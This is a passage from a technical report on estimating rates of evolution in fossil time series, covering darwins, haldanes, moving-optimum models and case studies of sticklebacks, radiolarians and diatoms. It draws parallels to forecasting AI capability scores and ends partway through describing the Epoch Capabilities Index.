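Hohmann and colleagues tested how much such gaps matter by simulating the growth of two carbonate platforms, thick deposits built mostly by marine organisms in shallow tropical water. One platform grew for 2 million years under an invented sea-level curve with slow, large swings. The other grew under the reconstructed sea level of the last 2.58 million years. On average, the rock recorded 54% of the elapsed time on the first platform and 46% on the second, but the longest gaps were almost four times as long on the first.

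They then simulated traits that followed stasis, a random walk or a random walk with a trend, and sampled them at every metre of rock. They produced 100 series for each type of change at each of five places per platform. As many real studies do, they ignored the gaps and assumed constant sedimentation. They then used paleoTS to see which model fitted best.

The share of time missing from the rock poorly predicted the distortion. The same lineages looked very different at two places where this share differed by only 2 percentage points, because one place had a few very long gaps. Many short gaps caused little distortion. Long gaps made steady trends look like sudden jumps but left stasis unchanged, because a trait in stasis accumulates no change during a gap.

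Surprisingly, the distortion hardly affected the choice of model. Hohmann and colleagues measured support by Akaike weights, which convert AICc scores into shares that add up to 1. For series with a trend, the correct model typically had a weight between 0.87 and 0.99 on the first platform and above 0.99 on the second. For random walks, its weight was only about 0.6 to 0.7, but undistorted series of the same length gave almost the same results.

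That lower support is mostly a feature of AICc. The trend model includes the plain random walk as a special case, so it always fits at least as well, and the plain random walk can score better only because its penalty is smaller. In the review published with Hopkins's commentary, Hunt calculates that in long series this limits the weight of the simpler model to 0.73, even when it is correct. In very short series, the penalty instead favors the simpler model too strongly. With five samples, adding a trend raises the penalty by 20 AICc points, so the trend model would have to make the data about 22,000 times as probable to match the plain random walk's score. In the simulations, paleoTS chose the plain random walk for every five-sample series with a trend.

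The test was also easy. Each sample had 100 specimens that differed little from one another, so sampling error was very small. Hunt calculates that direction accounted for 98% of the change in the simulated trend, more than in almost any real fossil series. Weaker trends might be harder to detect across long gaps. Hohmann and colleagues tested which model ranked highest but did not test whether its estimated rates were right.

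### Carrying age uncertainty into the fit

The input format of paleoTS and evoTS takes one age per sample and has no field for the error in that age. Reitan and colleagues likewise used a single set of dates in 2012 and left the effect of other age models to a later paper. They also treated algae that may have lived up to a thousand years apart as one sample, a minor simplification in a record of 57 million years.

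Methods for building evolutionary trees have gone further. The fossilized birth-death model, which describes how lineages split, die out and leave fossils, can account for uncertainty in the fossils' ages. For a single trait series, researchers could draw many plausible sets of dates from an age-depth model and refit the evolutionary model to each. The variation among the fits would show how much the dates matter. The draws would have to include possible gaps in the rock and shift neighbouring samples together when their dates depend on the same dated layer. Otherwise, most of the dating error would be mistaken for harmless independent noise. A full Bayesian analysis could estimate the dates and the evolutionary parameters together, but either fast evolution or a hidden gap could then explain a sudden jump in the trait.

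## Which number measures the pace of change?

The simplest measure of pace is the amount of change divided by the time it took. Evolutionary biologists use two standard units for this, the darwin and the haldane. Both usually give lower rates the further apart the two measurements are, so a rate measured over ten years is of little use for estimating the rate over a million. Researchers disagree about how much of this pattern is biological. Fitting a model and treating its parameters as rates avoids part of the problem, but a moving-optimum model has several parameters that could count as the pace.

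### Darwins and haldanes

The biologist J. B. S. Haldane proposed the darwin in 1949 as a unit for change by a factor of *e* (about 2.72) per million years. To calculate a rate in darwins, researchers take the natural logarithms of two measurements and divide the difference by the time in millions of years. A lineage that doubles in size in a million years evolves at 0.69 darwins. The fossil horses Haldane studied evolved at about 0.04 darwins, or 4% per million years. The rate at which the logarithm of METR's time horizon grows has the same form, but is measured per year.

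Haldane also suggested counting time in generations and change in standard deviations, because selection acts on the differences among individuals in each generation. Gingerich (2001), in *Rates of evolution on the time scale of the evolutionary process*, calls a change of one standard deviation per generation a haldane and illustrates it with human height. If one generation averages 171 cm and the next 172 cm, the means differ by about 0.005 on a logarithmic scale. The standard deviation among people is about 0.05 on that scale, so the rate is 0.1 haldanes.

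### Why longer intervals give lower rates

Let *d* be the change between two readings that are a time *t* apart. The rate is |*d*|/*t*, ignoring the direction of change. How it depends on *t* differs between the standard models:

- With a steady trend and no random change, *d* = *mt*. The rate is the size of *m* for every interval, so it is proportional to *t*⁰.
- In a random walk, *d* has a variance of σ²*t*. The average size of a normally distributed change is about 0.80 standard deviations, so the rate averages 0.80σ/√*t*, which is proportional to *t*^(−1/2).
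- In stasis, two readings are independent draws with the same variance ω. Their difference has a variance of 2ω whatever the interval, so the rate averages 0.80√(2ω)/*t*, which is proportional to *t*^(−1). Sampling error alone has the same effect.

On a plot of log rate against log interval, these exponents are the slopes of straight lines. For the invented score from earlier, the average rates in points per year are:

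| Process | Over 1 month | Over 1 year | Over 4 years | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady trend, *m* = 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Random walk, step variance 4 | 5.5 | 1.6 | 0.8 | −1/2 |
| Stasis, variance 4 | 27.1 | 2.3 | 0.6 | −1 |
| No real change, error variance 1 | 13.5 | 1.1 | 0.3 | −1 |

A score that never changes therefore seems to move at 13.5 points a year if someone measures it monthly. The same effect inflates the rates of change between successive AI releases.

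Real series mix these processes. For a random walk with a trend, measured with error variance ε, the average squared change over an interval *t* is *m*²*t*² + σ²*t* + 2ε. With the values in the table, the sampling-error term is the largest for intervals up to about half a year, and the trend term is the largest for longer intervals.

The rate can also rise for a while as the interval lengthens. In *Revisiting evolutionary rate–time relationships*, De Lisle and Svensson (2025) simulated a population that starts at its optimum just as the optimum begins to move steadily. The population's rate rose until its lag behind the optimum levelled off. In the earlier example, where the optimum rises by 14 points a year and the pull strength is 4, the rate averages 5.2 points a year over the first three months and 13.1 over the first four years. Someone who saw only the early part could mistake this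 temporary rise for a lasting acceleration.

### What causes the pattern in real data?

Gingerich used the slope to work out how lineages evolve, starting with a breeding experiment on mice. Over 23 generations, the geneticist D. S. Falconer selected six lines for large size and six for small size, and bred six more without selection. The selected lines had slopes of −0.24 and −0.15, fairly close to the 0 of a steady trend, while the unselected lines had a slope of −0.84. Published rates gave slopes of −1.05 for living populations and −1.02 for fossils, almost exactly what stasis would produce.

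Gingerich then extended the fitted lines back to an interval of one generation and concluded that populations commonly change by about 0.2 standard deviations per generation. On this view, evolution is fast but stays within narrow limits. Even at 0.1 standard deviations per generation, mammal body sizes changing at random would cover the range from shrew to blue whale in about 65,000 generations, less than 1% of the time mammals have had. *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size* (2022) applied the same method to 233 specimens from the last 3.2 million years.

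Extrapolating back to one generation is vulnerable to sampling error. Suppose a lineage never changes and each sample has 25 specimens. Each sample mean has a standard error of 0.2 standard deviations, so the means of any two samples differ by 0.23 standard deviations on average. The method would then give a rate of about 0.23 haldanes, although the true rate is zero. Hunt (2012), in *Measuring rates of phenotypic evolution and the inseparability of tempo and mode*, found in simulations that estimates obtained this way often reflect sampling error more than the actual pace. In some realistic conditions, widely spaced samples don't contain enough information to infer the rate per generation.

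O'Meara and Beaulieu (2024), in *Noise leads to the perceived increase in evolutionary rates over short time scales*, attribute nearly all of this increase to noise. They write an observed rate as the true change plus the difference between two measurement errors, all divided by the time interval. As the interval shrinks, the error part grows without limit. They fitted a curve with an error part, a constant part and a linear part to five datasets covering body size, DNA, speciation and extinction. The error part was positive in all five best fits and made up much of the estimated rate over short intervals.

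Shuffling the amounts of change among the intervals destroys any real connection between change and time. In the largest dataset, with 5,886 records of body size, curves fitted to shuffled data explained an average of 85.6% of the variation in the real rates, compared with 86.9% for the curve fitted to the real data. For DNA, however, shuffling made the fit substantially worse.

This is strong evidence that the amount of change in body size is nearly unrelated to the time interval. It is weaker evidence that measurement error is the reason, because real fluctuation around a fixed optimum would give the same result. Such compilations often lack the separate error estimates that could distinguish the two explanations.

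De Lisle and Svensson reach a similar conclusion by algebra. The log of a rate is log change minus log time, so the slope of log rate against log time always equals the slope of log change against log time, minus 1. A slope of −1 therefore means only that change and time are unrelated, and a positive slope requires change to accelerate. They found a slope of −0.83, statistically indistinguishable from −1, even for changes within a single generation (mostly in harvested fish), which can't be evolution from one generation to the next.

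Across six datasets, the spread of the time intervals explained 99.5% of the differences in how strongly rate and time vary together. That figure depends heavily on the body-size data, whose intervals run from years to many millions of years. Without that dataset, the spread explained only 39%, though the algebra still holds.

In *Three modes of evolution?*, Hansen (2024) attributes the changes in slope to biology. In fossil series the slope is close to −1, so changes are about as large over a hundred years as over a hundred thousand. Over still longer spans it moves toward −1/2, as in a random walk. Hansen argues that simple models of a single trait can't easily explain such shifts, and proposes three connected modes of evolution at different time scales, with predicted slopes of roughly 0 over a few generations, then −1, then −1/2.

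De Lisle and Svensson fitted three straight segments to the body-size data and got slopes of −0.72, −1.19 and −0.23. The shallow, steep, shallow order fits the hypothesis, but the slopes differ significantly from the predicted values, and a line with seven breaks fitted much better. Sexual traits measured over 3 to 26 generations had a slope of −1.31, where the hypothesis predicts about 0. These data pool many lineages, though, so they can't rule out three modes within a single lineage.

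### Rates as model parameters

Hunt proposes treating a rate as a parameter of a model instead of dividing change by time. The parameter is the trend rate for a trend, the step variance for a random walk, and the variance around the fixed value for stasis. In simulations, maximum likelihood estimated all three accurately however the samples were spaced, but only when the fitted model was the one that had generated the data.

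The step variance, σ², shows why this condition matters. In a random walk without sampling error, the squared change divided by time averages σ² over any interval. If the trait is in stasis, the result falls as the interval grows, while under a steady trend it equals *m*²*t*, which rises. Harmon, Pennell and colleagues (2021), in *Causes and Consequences of Apparent Timescaling Across All Estimated Evolutionary Rates*, therefore separate errors in the data from errors in the choice of model, since either can make a rate depend on the interval. Darwins and haldanes are true rates only if the trait changes linearly over time.

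Real lineages often don't follow a random walk. Hunt (2007), in *Rates of Phenotypic Evolution*, estimated the random-walk rate for a large set of fossil series and found that it still fell with elapsed time. Dividing by time can't explain the decline, because this rate doesn't depend on interval length when a trait follows a random walk. Traits changed less over the long term than their short-term fluctuations would predict, which suggests that selection or something else limits how far they move. In the 2012 paper, all three parameters showed some relationship with interval length. Hunt concludes that no measure is likely to work for all traits and time scales, but considers the step variance particularly promising.

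De Lisle and Svensson are less convinced that parameters solve the problem, because the haldane is itself the parameter of a model with constant directional selection, and every model is wrong to some degree. They prefer to plot the amount of change against time directly. This avoids the misleading ratio of change to time, but a forecast still needs a model of how change accumulates.

### The candidates in a moving-optimum model

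The moving-optimum model with a trend has four parameters that someone might call the pace. Once the lag has settled, the average squared change between two readings a time *D* apart is

m²D² + σ_θ² [D − (1 − e^(−αD))/α] + σ² (1 − e^(−αD))/α + 2ε

The terms come from the trend, the optimum's random movement, the trait's own random changes, and sampling error. If there is a trend, its term eventually becomes larger than all the others.

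| Parameter | Unit for an AI score | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Trend rate, *m* | Points per year | How fast does the series rise on average in the long run? |
| Step variance of the optimum, σ_θ² | Squared points per year | How far does the optimum wander from its expected path? |
| Step variance of the trait, σ² | Squared points per year | How much does the trait change at random, apart from the pull? |
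| Pull strength, α | Per year | How quickly does the trait close its distance to the optimum? |

The pull strength is a poor measure of progress, because even a trait with a half-life of one week makes no net progress if it is already at a fixed optimum. Hansen, Bolstad and Tsuboi (2021), in *Analyzing Disparity and Rates of Morphological Evolution with Model-Based Phylogenetic Comparative Methods*, note that the parameters of Ornstein-Uhlenbeck models are harder to interpret as rates. They suggest reading the parameters together, as a description of how evolution speeds up and slows down in relation to an optimum.

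The equation also shows that the pull can't be estimated if the two step variances are equal and there is no trend. The terms containing α then cancel, leaving σ²*D* plus sampling error. The true trait behaves exactly like a plain random walk, so the half-life can't be recovered from any amount of data. We could still get an estimate by assuming something about the starting point, such as that the trait began at its optimum.

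If the trait's own changes are large, the pull toward the optimum is fast and the optimum wanders slowly, the exponent goes from −1/2 to −1 and back to −1/2 as the time interval lengthens. A shift from −1 to −1/2 therefore doesn't by itself prove that the mode of evolution changed. This leaves open whether realistic parameter values could keep the exponent near −1 for as long as fossils suggest.

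The expected speed at a particular moment is the pull strength times the current distance to the optimum, so none of the four parameters gives it. At the end of the first Kalman filter cycle above, the estimated score was 107.2 and the estimated optimum was 110.9. With a half-life of one year, the score should be rising at about 2.6 points a year, even though the trend rate in that example is zero.

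### Why AI forecasts need the trend rate

The preference for variances makes sense for fossils because many lineages have little trend to estimate. *Approaches to Macroevolution* describes sustained directional change as the least frequent pattern in the fossil record. Hansen and colleagues argue that over long time scales a rate has to be the variance of change per unit of time, because evolution keeps changing speed and direction. They add that estimating variances accurately takes larger samples than estimating a trend. Even for a plain random walk without sampling error, the standard error of a step variance estimated from 13 readings would be about 40% of the variance itself.

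An AI forecaster usually wants to know when models will reach a certain level, which depends on the direction of change. The step variance doesn't indicate direction, since it can be the same whether a series tends to rise, fall or stay level. The trend rate gives the expected gain, and on a logarithmic scale, such as the one used for the time horizon, it converts directly into a doubling time, ln(2)/*m*. The forecaster still needs the step variance of the optimum, because it determines how quickly the forecast's uncertainty grows.

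The standard moving-optimum model has no trend rate, so its other parameters have to account for a steady rise. The effect is easiest to calculate for a plain random walk, one of the model's limiting cases. Suppose a score rises by exactly 14 points a year, with no random change or sampling error, and a new reading arrives every 53 days, the average gap between record releases in the frontier series. The best-fitting random walk without a trend has a step variance of *m*²*D*, where *m* is the yearly rise and *D* is the gap in years. This is about 28 squared points per year. Its forecast for the next year is no change, with a standard deviation of 5.3 points, while the true score rises by 14.

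The estimate also depends on the release schedule. The same steady progress would give a step variance of about 16 with monthly readings and 196 with yearly readings. If companies released models more often, an analyst who used that number as the pace of AI would wrongly conclude that progress had slowed.

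## How well have these models worked on fossils?

Ornstein-Uhlenbeck models have given their clearest results on a lineage that started far from a fixed optimum and left many samples as it approached. The evidence for moving optima is weaker. In the best-documented case, a moving optimum fits about as well as a plain random walk or a single sudden shift, and the data barely constrain the strength of the pull toward the optimum.

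### Sticklebacks approaching a fixed optimum

About 10 million years ago, a lake-dwelling stickleback called *Gasterosteus doryssus* lost much of its armour. In 2006, Bell, Travis and Blouw traced the loss through more than 7,000 years of well-preserved sediment. They counted the spines on the back and the touching pterygiophores (the bones that support the spines), and scored how complete the pelvis was. All three measures declined, probably because the lake had few predators, but the analysis could not rule out neutral evolution, in which a trait changes by chance alone.

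In *Evolution toward a new adaptive optimum* (2008), Hunt, Bell and Travis got a clearer answer by changing the method in two ways. They compared the models by Akaike score instead of testing neutral evolution as a null hypothesis. They also replaced the model of constant directional selection with one in which a population evolves toward a fixed fitness peak, slowing down as it gets closer. For all three traits, they found that this fixed-optimum model "decisively outperforms" neutral evolution.

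Voje later refitted two of the three traits together, using 54 samples, and left out the pelvic score because its steps don't represent equal amounts of change. The data are about 84 million times as probable under a model with a separate fixed optimum for each trait as under two independent random walks. The fixed-optimum model has four more parameters, but its AICc is still better by 26 units.

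The pull strength is also fairly well determined, with a standard error of about a quarter of the estimate for each trait. The half-lives are 1,338 years for the spines and 1,276 years for the pterygiophores, so the series is at least five half-lives long, with several samples per half-life. For spines, the fish also started about nine stationary standard deviations from the optimum, which makes their movement toward it easy to tell from random fluctuation.

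It is less certain that the optima stood still. Voje also tried models in which a change in one trait moves the optimum of the other, and concluded that the data don't support them. But the published AICc differences don't match the published scores. By the scores, the two versions with a one-way effect are only 1.7 and 1.8 units behind the best model, not 3.6 and 4.0. Recalculating the Akaike weights raises the combined weight of the models with such effects from 0.19 to 0.38, which is too high to dismiss them.

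### A radiolarian with several possible histories

Kellogg's series for the radiolarian *Eucyrtidium calvertense* includes a natural experiment, because the lineage lived apart from its sister species, *E. matuyamai*, for the first 1.70 million years and then shared the same waters with it for 1.97 million years. While they lived together, *E. calvertense* became about 10% smaller and *E. matuyamai* about 25% larger. Kellogg interpreted this as character displacement, in which competing species evolve to become less alike.

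If so, the optimum for size may have jumped when the species met. Voje tested this with a model that has one fixed optimum before the meeting and another after it, each with its own pull strength and step variance. These are the results for the main candidates:

| Model | Parameters | Log-likelihood | AICc units behind the best | Akaike weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two fixed optima, with a sudden shift | 8 | 95.0 | 0 | 0.25 |
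| Moving optimum, lineage starts at it | 4 | 89.5 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| Random walk | 2 | 87.0 | 0.82 | 0.17 |
| Random walk with falling step variance | 3 | 88.0 | 0.93 | 0.16 |
| Random walk with a trend | 3 | 87.4 | 2.15 | 0.09 |
| One fixed optimum | 4 | 88.1 | 3.21 | 0.05 |
| Moving optimum, separate starting optimum | 5 | 88.1 | 5.70 | 0.02 |
| Stasis | 2 | 59.6 | 55.56 | 0.00 |

The data clearly rule out stasis around a single value, but they rule out little else. In the best model, the optimum falls from about 92 to 80 micrometres, a change of 0.15 on the logarithmic scale. The fitted random walk has a standard deviation of 0.2 over the whole series, so a lineage with no optimum could easily have shrunk this much.

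The sudden-shift model's narrow lead over the moving-optimum model also depends on how one counts parameters. The date of the shift is one of its eight parameters. If the arrival of the sister species fixed that date in advance, the penalty arguably should not include it, and leaving it out would increase the lead from 0.4 to 3.3 units.

Voje's tables list two versions of the moving-optimum model, and their labels seem to be swapped. An asterisk is meant to mark the version in which the lineage starts at or near its optimum, but it appears beside the five-parameter version, which estimates a separate starting optimum.

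Another problem with the five-parameter fit is that the search apparently stopped at a local peak of the likelihood. The model contains the four-parameter version as a special case, so its maximum log-likelihood must be at least 89.5. The reported value is 88.1, the same as for one fixed optimum, and the estimated step variance of the optimum is zero. Even with a log-likelihood of 89.5, the five-parameter version would be 2.5 AICc units worse than the four-parameter version because of its extra parameter.

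### What does a pull strength of 206 ± 325 mean?

In the four-parameter fit, the estimated pull strength is 206, with a standard error of 325. Voje set the length of the whole series to one unit of time, so a pull strength of 206 corresponds to a half-life of about 12,000 years. The average gap between samples is 76,000 years, or about six half-lives, so only 1.4% of any deviation from the optimum should remain by the next sample.

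This explains the large standard error. If the pull were twice as strong, almost nothing would remain after the average gap, instead of 1.4%, and 49 noisy samples are too few to detect that difference. The likelihood is therefore nearly flat toward higher values. A standard error calculated from the curvature at the peak still gives a symmetric range, and two standard errors either way would run from −444 to 856. About a third of that range is impossible, because the pull strength can't be negative in this model.

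Removing the pull turns the model into a plain random walk and makes the data about 12 times less probable, so the standard error also doesn't show that a pull of zero fits equally well. With 49 samples, the two extra parameters must make the data about 10 times more probable to offset their AICc penalty, so AICc only narrowly favors the moving optimum. With 13 readings, as in the AI frontier series, the same two parameters would have to make the data about 49 times more probable.

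The data constrain the size of the scatter better than the strength of the pull. The trait's own step variance is also poorly known, at 0.22 ± 0.29, but when the pull is strong the fit depends mainly on the ratio σ²/(2α). This ratio is the stationary variance, and it gives a standard deviation of about 2.3% of body size. Voje therefore describes the fit as white noise around a randomly moving peak, which is the local level model. The fit gives little information about how fast the radiolarian adapted.

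The estimated half-life also depends heavily on the choice of model. With one fixed optimum, it is about 790,000 years, or 64 times as long as with a moving optimum. With two fixed optima, it is 27,000 years before the species met and 135,000 years afterwards. The well-supported values range from zero to about 150,000 years for the earlier phase and from about 70,000 to 1.16 million years for the later one, so the two ranges overlap. Both ranges are too narrow because they were calculated with the other parameters held at their best estimates.

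The choice of model also changes the apparent pace. The step variance is 0.04 for the plain random walk but only 0.02 for the moving optimum, which treats part of the change between samples as temporary scatter. That scatter may be biological, or it may be sampling error that was underestimated. A sample of 25 skeletons would produce an extra 2.3% of scatter if individual sizes varied by about 12%, so a moderate underestimate of the error could create the whole effect.

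Voje writes that ignoring sampling error would unduly favour the random walk over the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck model. Here it should unduly favour the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck model instead, because independent errors look like scatter around a moving optimum.

### Two lakes with different histories

Lake sediment can provide much more closely spaced samples. In *Evolution in fossil time series reconciles observations in micro- and macroevolution* (2024), Voje, Saito-Kato and Spanbauer studied size in two diatom lineages, one from Lake Titicaca in South America and one from Lake Biwa in Japan. Each series covers a few hundred thousand years. The optimum moved randomly and continuously in one lineage and shifted rapidly in the other, by an amount typical of the difference between species. Both lineages changed quickly and erratically and kept readapting toward their optimum.

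Saito-Kato's *Lake sediments as an unique evolutionary record of diatoms* describes 245 sediment samples from 240,000 years of Lake Biwa's history, spaced 200 to 5,000 years apart and about 1,000 on average. If the radiolarian had a half-life of 12,000 years and had left such a record, there would be about 12 samples per half-life instead of one every six half-lives.

Earlier studies had described sudden changes in both lakes. Spanbauer, Fritz and Baker (2018), in *Punctuated changes in the morphology of an endemic diatom from Lake Titicaca*, fitted evolutionary models and concluded that size had changed in bursts. Saito-Kato, Tanimura and colleagues (2015), in *Morphological evolution of Stephanodiscus (Bacillariophyta) in Lake Biwa*, found a "continuous but punctuated" pattern. A continuously moving optimum now fits one of these lineages best, so bursts in a series don't necessarily mean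 that the optimum jumped. A random walk also has quiet stretches and stretches where many changes happen to go in the same direction.

Diatom cells tend to shrink over repeated divisions until sexual reproduction restores their size, so the average size in a sample partly depends on where the population was in this cycle. A sampling-error estimate based on the number of cells wouldn't cover these population-wide shifts, and they could appear in a fitted model as movements of the optimum. The published data include a second Biwa series with only the largest 20% of cells in each sample, which should be less sensitive to the cycle.

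### How well do simulations recover the true values?

The best way to test an estimator is to run it on simulated data with known parameters. Voje's software usually recovers the parameters of the moving-optimum model, with some outliers. For models of several traits at once, Voje found that estimates for random walks were unbiased with only about 10 samples. When the models included a pull toward an optimum, the estimates of each trait's own pull strength and optimum were precise even in short series. The effect of one trait on another's optimum was harder to estimate, but the median estimate was close to the true value in short series and closer in longer ones.

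A method can be right on average but unreliable for a single series. In *A Critical Look at Directional Random Walk Modeling of Sparse Fossil Data*, Ergon (2026) simulated 1,000 random walks with a trend rate and a step variance of 0.1 each. Each walk lasted 1,000 time steps and was sampled ten times. With very small sampling errors, the estimated step variance averaged 0.087, with a standard deviation of 0.043 between runs.

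Ergon then raised the variance among specimens from 1 to 400 to match the errors in real fossil data. The average estimate hardly changed, but the estimates' standard deviation rose to 0.188, more than twice the average. In 397 of the 1,000 runs, the estimated variance was negative, which is impossible for a real variance. With irregular dates and varying numbers of specimens, the estimate was negative in 439 runs.

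The cause is a lack of information. Between neighbouring samples, random change contributed a variance of 10 and sampling error contributed about 27. The estimator has to subtract the large, known sampling variance from an observed variance that is uncertain because it comes from only nine differences. The same thing happened with all four real series that Ergon analysed, including one of stickleback fin rays (not the armour traits above).

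The trend rate was much easier to estimate. With evenly spaced samples, the estimates averaged 0.100 in both cases, and their standard deviation rose only from 0.011 to 0.012. Most of that spread is the unavoidable uncertainty from random change, σ/√*T*, which is 0.0105 here. The same limit applies to the radiolarian, whose fitted trend is a decline of 0.19 log units over the whole series, with a standard error of 0.19, close to the 0.2 given by σ/√*T*.

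When the estimated step variance is negative, researchers usually set it to zero, and the model becomes a straight line with sampling error. This makes the trend look more certain than it is. In the simulation with evenly spaced, noisy samples, fitting this line would give a standard error of about 0.004 for the trend rate, a third of the actual variation between runs. A short series can therefore appear to show steady progress because noise hides its random changes.

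Ergon recommends generalised least squares, a form of regression that accounts for correlated readings, because the fossil method's slopes could be up to 50% too high or too low by comparison. But Ergon tested the method based on differences between neighbouring readings, so this criticism of the slopes applies less to the joint method in paleoTS and evoTS. The difficulty with the step variance should remain, since it comes from the data.

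### False support on evolutionary trees

The best-known warning about Ornstein-Uhlenbeck models comes from a different kind of data, living species on an evolutionary tree. Cooper, Thomas and colleagues (2015), in *A cautionary note on the use of Ornstein Uhlenbeck models*, simulated random walks on thousands of trees and tested whether a model with one fixed optimum fitted significantly better. They then repeated the test with noise that the fitted models didn't account for. The amount of noise equalled the random change expected over 1%, 5% or 10% of the tree's height. The model with a pull won this often on one type of tree:

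| Species | No noise | 1% noise | 5% noise | 10% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 9.5% | 15.7% | 31.8% | 47.8% |
| 100 | 7.8% | 25.1% | 80.7% | 95.7% |
| 1,000 | 3.9% | 99.5% | 100% | 100% |

Without noise, small trees are the main problem. The error rate reached 19% on trees of 25 species where new species had formed increasingly fast toward the present. Half of the published studies that Cooper and colleagues surveyed had 58 species or fewer. They found that acceptable error rates required more than 200 species, but recommended simulations rather than a fixed minimum.

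With noisy data, false findings of a pull toward an optimum become more common as trees get larger. Cooper and colleagues point out that the test is right to reject a pure random walk, because noisy data don't follow one. The mistake is to infer a pull from that rejection, because noise, like a pull, makes related species less alike. Bayesian methods helped only partly. With 5% noise and 100 species, they still favoured the pull in 36% of runs.

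When Grabowski and colleagues reran the noise-free simulations, they counted a clear error only if the upper end of the half-life's support interval was below the height of the tree. In the worst case, with 25 species, the test wrongly rejected the random walk in 8 of 50 runs, but only one of these was a clear error. They also showed that including the error variance in the model largely solves the noise problem.

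Grabowski and colleagues also object that biologists mainly use these models to ask whether species in different environments have different optima, which Cooper and colleagues didn't test. That objection doesn't apply to fossil series, where, as they acknowledge, researchers often do fit a single optimum. Noise can imitate a pull toward an optimum in single lineages too, although the percentages don't carry over because they depend on the shape of the tree.

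Checking the half-life is less useful for models with a moving optimum. When such a model is fitted to a random walk with unrecognised noise, the estimated half-life is very short rather than suspiciously long, so it would look like evidence of rapid adaptation. The radiolarian's half-life of 12,000 years could be an example.

Simulation is a better check, as Cooper and colleagues recommend. For the radiolarian, one could generate random walks with the fitted step variance and the real dates, add sampling errors, and count how often the moving-optimum model is favored by at least 0.4 AICc units. Repeating this with sampling errors somewhat larger than assumed would show how much the result depends on their size.

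### Parameters that more data cannot fix

Some parameters remain uncertain no matter how many species or samples researchers add. Ho and Ané analysed this problem for evolutionary trees in *Intrinsic inference difficulties for trait evolution with Ornstein-Uhlenbeck models* (2014). All living species are equally far in time from their common ancestor, so with one fixed optimum they all have the same expected value, a weighted average of the starting value and the optimum.

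Suppose the common ancestor lived one half-life ago. A starting value of 100 and an optimum of 110 then give an expected value of 105, but so do a starting value of 95 and an optimum of 115. Even measurements from a thousand living species can't distinguish these histories. Cooper and colleagues note that programs that estimate both values sometimes return an optimum far outside the range of the data.

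Fossils from different dates solve this problem. After two half-lives, the expected value is 107.5 in the first history and 110 in the other. This works well for the sticklebacks because their series includes both the approach and the level stretch after it.

With a single lineage, denser sampling over a fixed span eventually stops improving the estimate of the pull strength, as explained earlier. The same is true of the optimum's step variance. Over a very short gap *D*, the trait's own changes have a variance of about σ²*D*, while the optimum's movement adds only about σ_θ²α²*D*³/3. Halving the gap halves the trait's part but cuts the optimum's part to an eighth. Very close readings can therefore determine the trait's own step variance, but they add little information about how the optimum moves.

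The radiolarian series is far from that limit. If the estimated half-life is roughly right, its samples are about six half-lives apart, and closer sampling would help a great deal. Samples every 10,000 to 15,000 years would show whether deviations fade gradually or are independent from one sample to the next.

### Is the best model good enough?

Because AICc only ranks the candidate models, *Assessing adequacy of models of phyletic evolution in the fossil record* (2018) provides tests of whether a model is adequate in absolute terms. Voje's R package adePEM runs these tests by parametric bootstrap, simulating many series from the fitted model and comparing them with the real one.

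The comparison uses features that the model should reproduce. In stasis, for example, neighbouring deviations from the average should be uncorrelated, long runs on the same side of the average should be rare, and the deviations shouldn't grow or shrink over time. If the real series is more extreme than nearly all the simulated ones in any of these respects, the model doesn't describe it adequately.

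Voje, Starrfelt and Liow (2018), in *Model adequacy and microevolutionary explanations for stasis in the fossil record*, applied adequacy tests to the stasis model. Of 572 fossil series, 263 fitted stasis better than the alternatives, but only 172 of those passed the tests. In the other third or so, stasis was the best of the models compared but still described the data poorly. Passing is weak evidence when a series is short, because a few noisy readings rarely depart far enough from the model to fail.

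Voje, Starrfelt and Liow used the 172 series that passed to test what causes stasis. In Lande's model of a population near a fixed optimum, the stationary variance is approximately (*w*² + *P*)/(2*N*), where *w* is the width of the fitness curve, *P* is the variance among individuals and *N* is the effective population size. Heritability cancels out, and larger populations should fluctuate less. They found no correlation between the variance of the traits and rough proxies for population size. They suggest that the optimum itself may fluctuate within limits, whereas in the standard moving-optimum model the optimum can wander any distance.

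The moving-optimum model has had less scrutiny of this kind. *Files in klvoje/adePEM* lists tests for stasis, the random walk with and without a trend, the fixed-optimum model and a random walk with a falling step variance, but none for a moving optimum. Researchers can still run the same check by simulating series from the fitted model with the real dates and sampling errors. They can also check the prediction errors from a Kalman filter.

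## What do AI capability scores measure, and how noisy are they?

A simple formula gives the sampling error of a fossil sample, but no such formula exists for AI capability scores. Researchers estimate these scores from results on many different tests, the estimates depend on one another, and the newest AI models score close to the limit of what many of the tests can measure.

### Why one benchmark is not enough

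The closest counterpart to a fossil trait would be the score on a single benchmark, but that score responds to capability only within a limited range. It stays near 0% when the benchmark is far too hard for an AI model and near 100% when the benchmark is far too easy. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* notes that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, which is too short for studying long trends.

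An S-shaped curve describes the relationship:

expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−λ(C − B)))

Here *C* is the AI model's capability, *B* is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and λ is the benchmark's slope. An AI model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4 ECI points, but different slopes. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with a slope of 0.21, raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 13 ECI points. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks with a slope of 0.08, it takes about 35.

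On a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, a gain of 5 ECI points raises a score of 50% to 74%, but a score of 98% only to 99.3%. Steady progress therefore seems to slow and stop when it is measured in raw percentages. A fixed-optimum model would fit such a series well, much as it fits the sticklebacks, and would put the optimum near 100%. That optimum would reflect the test's maximum score, so it couldn't be used to predict where AI progress will end.

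### How the ECI combines benchmarks

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* deals with the limited range by fitting the curves of many benchmarks together. Its data contain 1,324 scores of 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible combinations. The fit finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimise the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty for extreme values. Two AI models can be compared without having taken the same test, as long as other AI models connect the tests they did take. The fit doesn't use release dates.

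The data alone can't fix the scale. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling them while halving the slopes. The paper therefore gives WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The published ECI uses two AI models as anchors instead, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150:

ECI = 130 + 20 × (C − C_Sonnet)/(C_GPT-5 − C_Sonnet)

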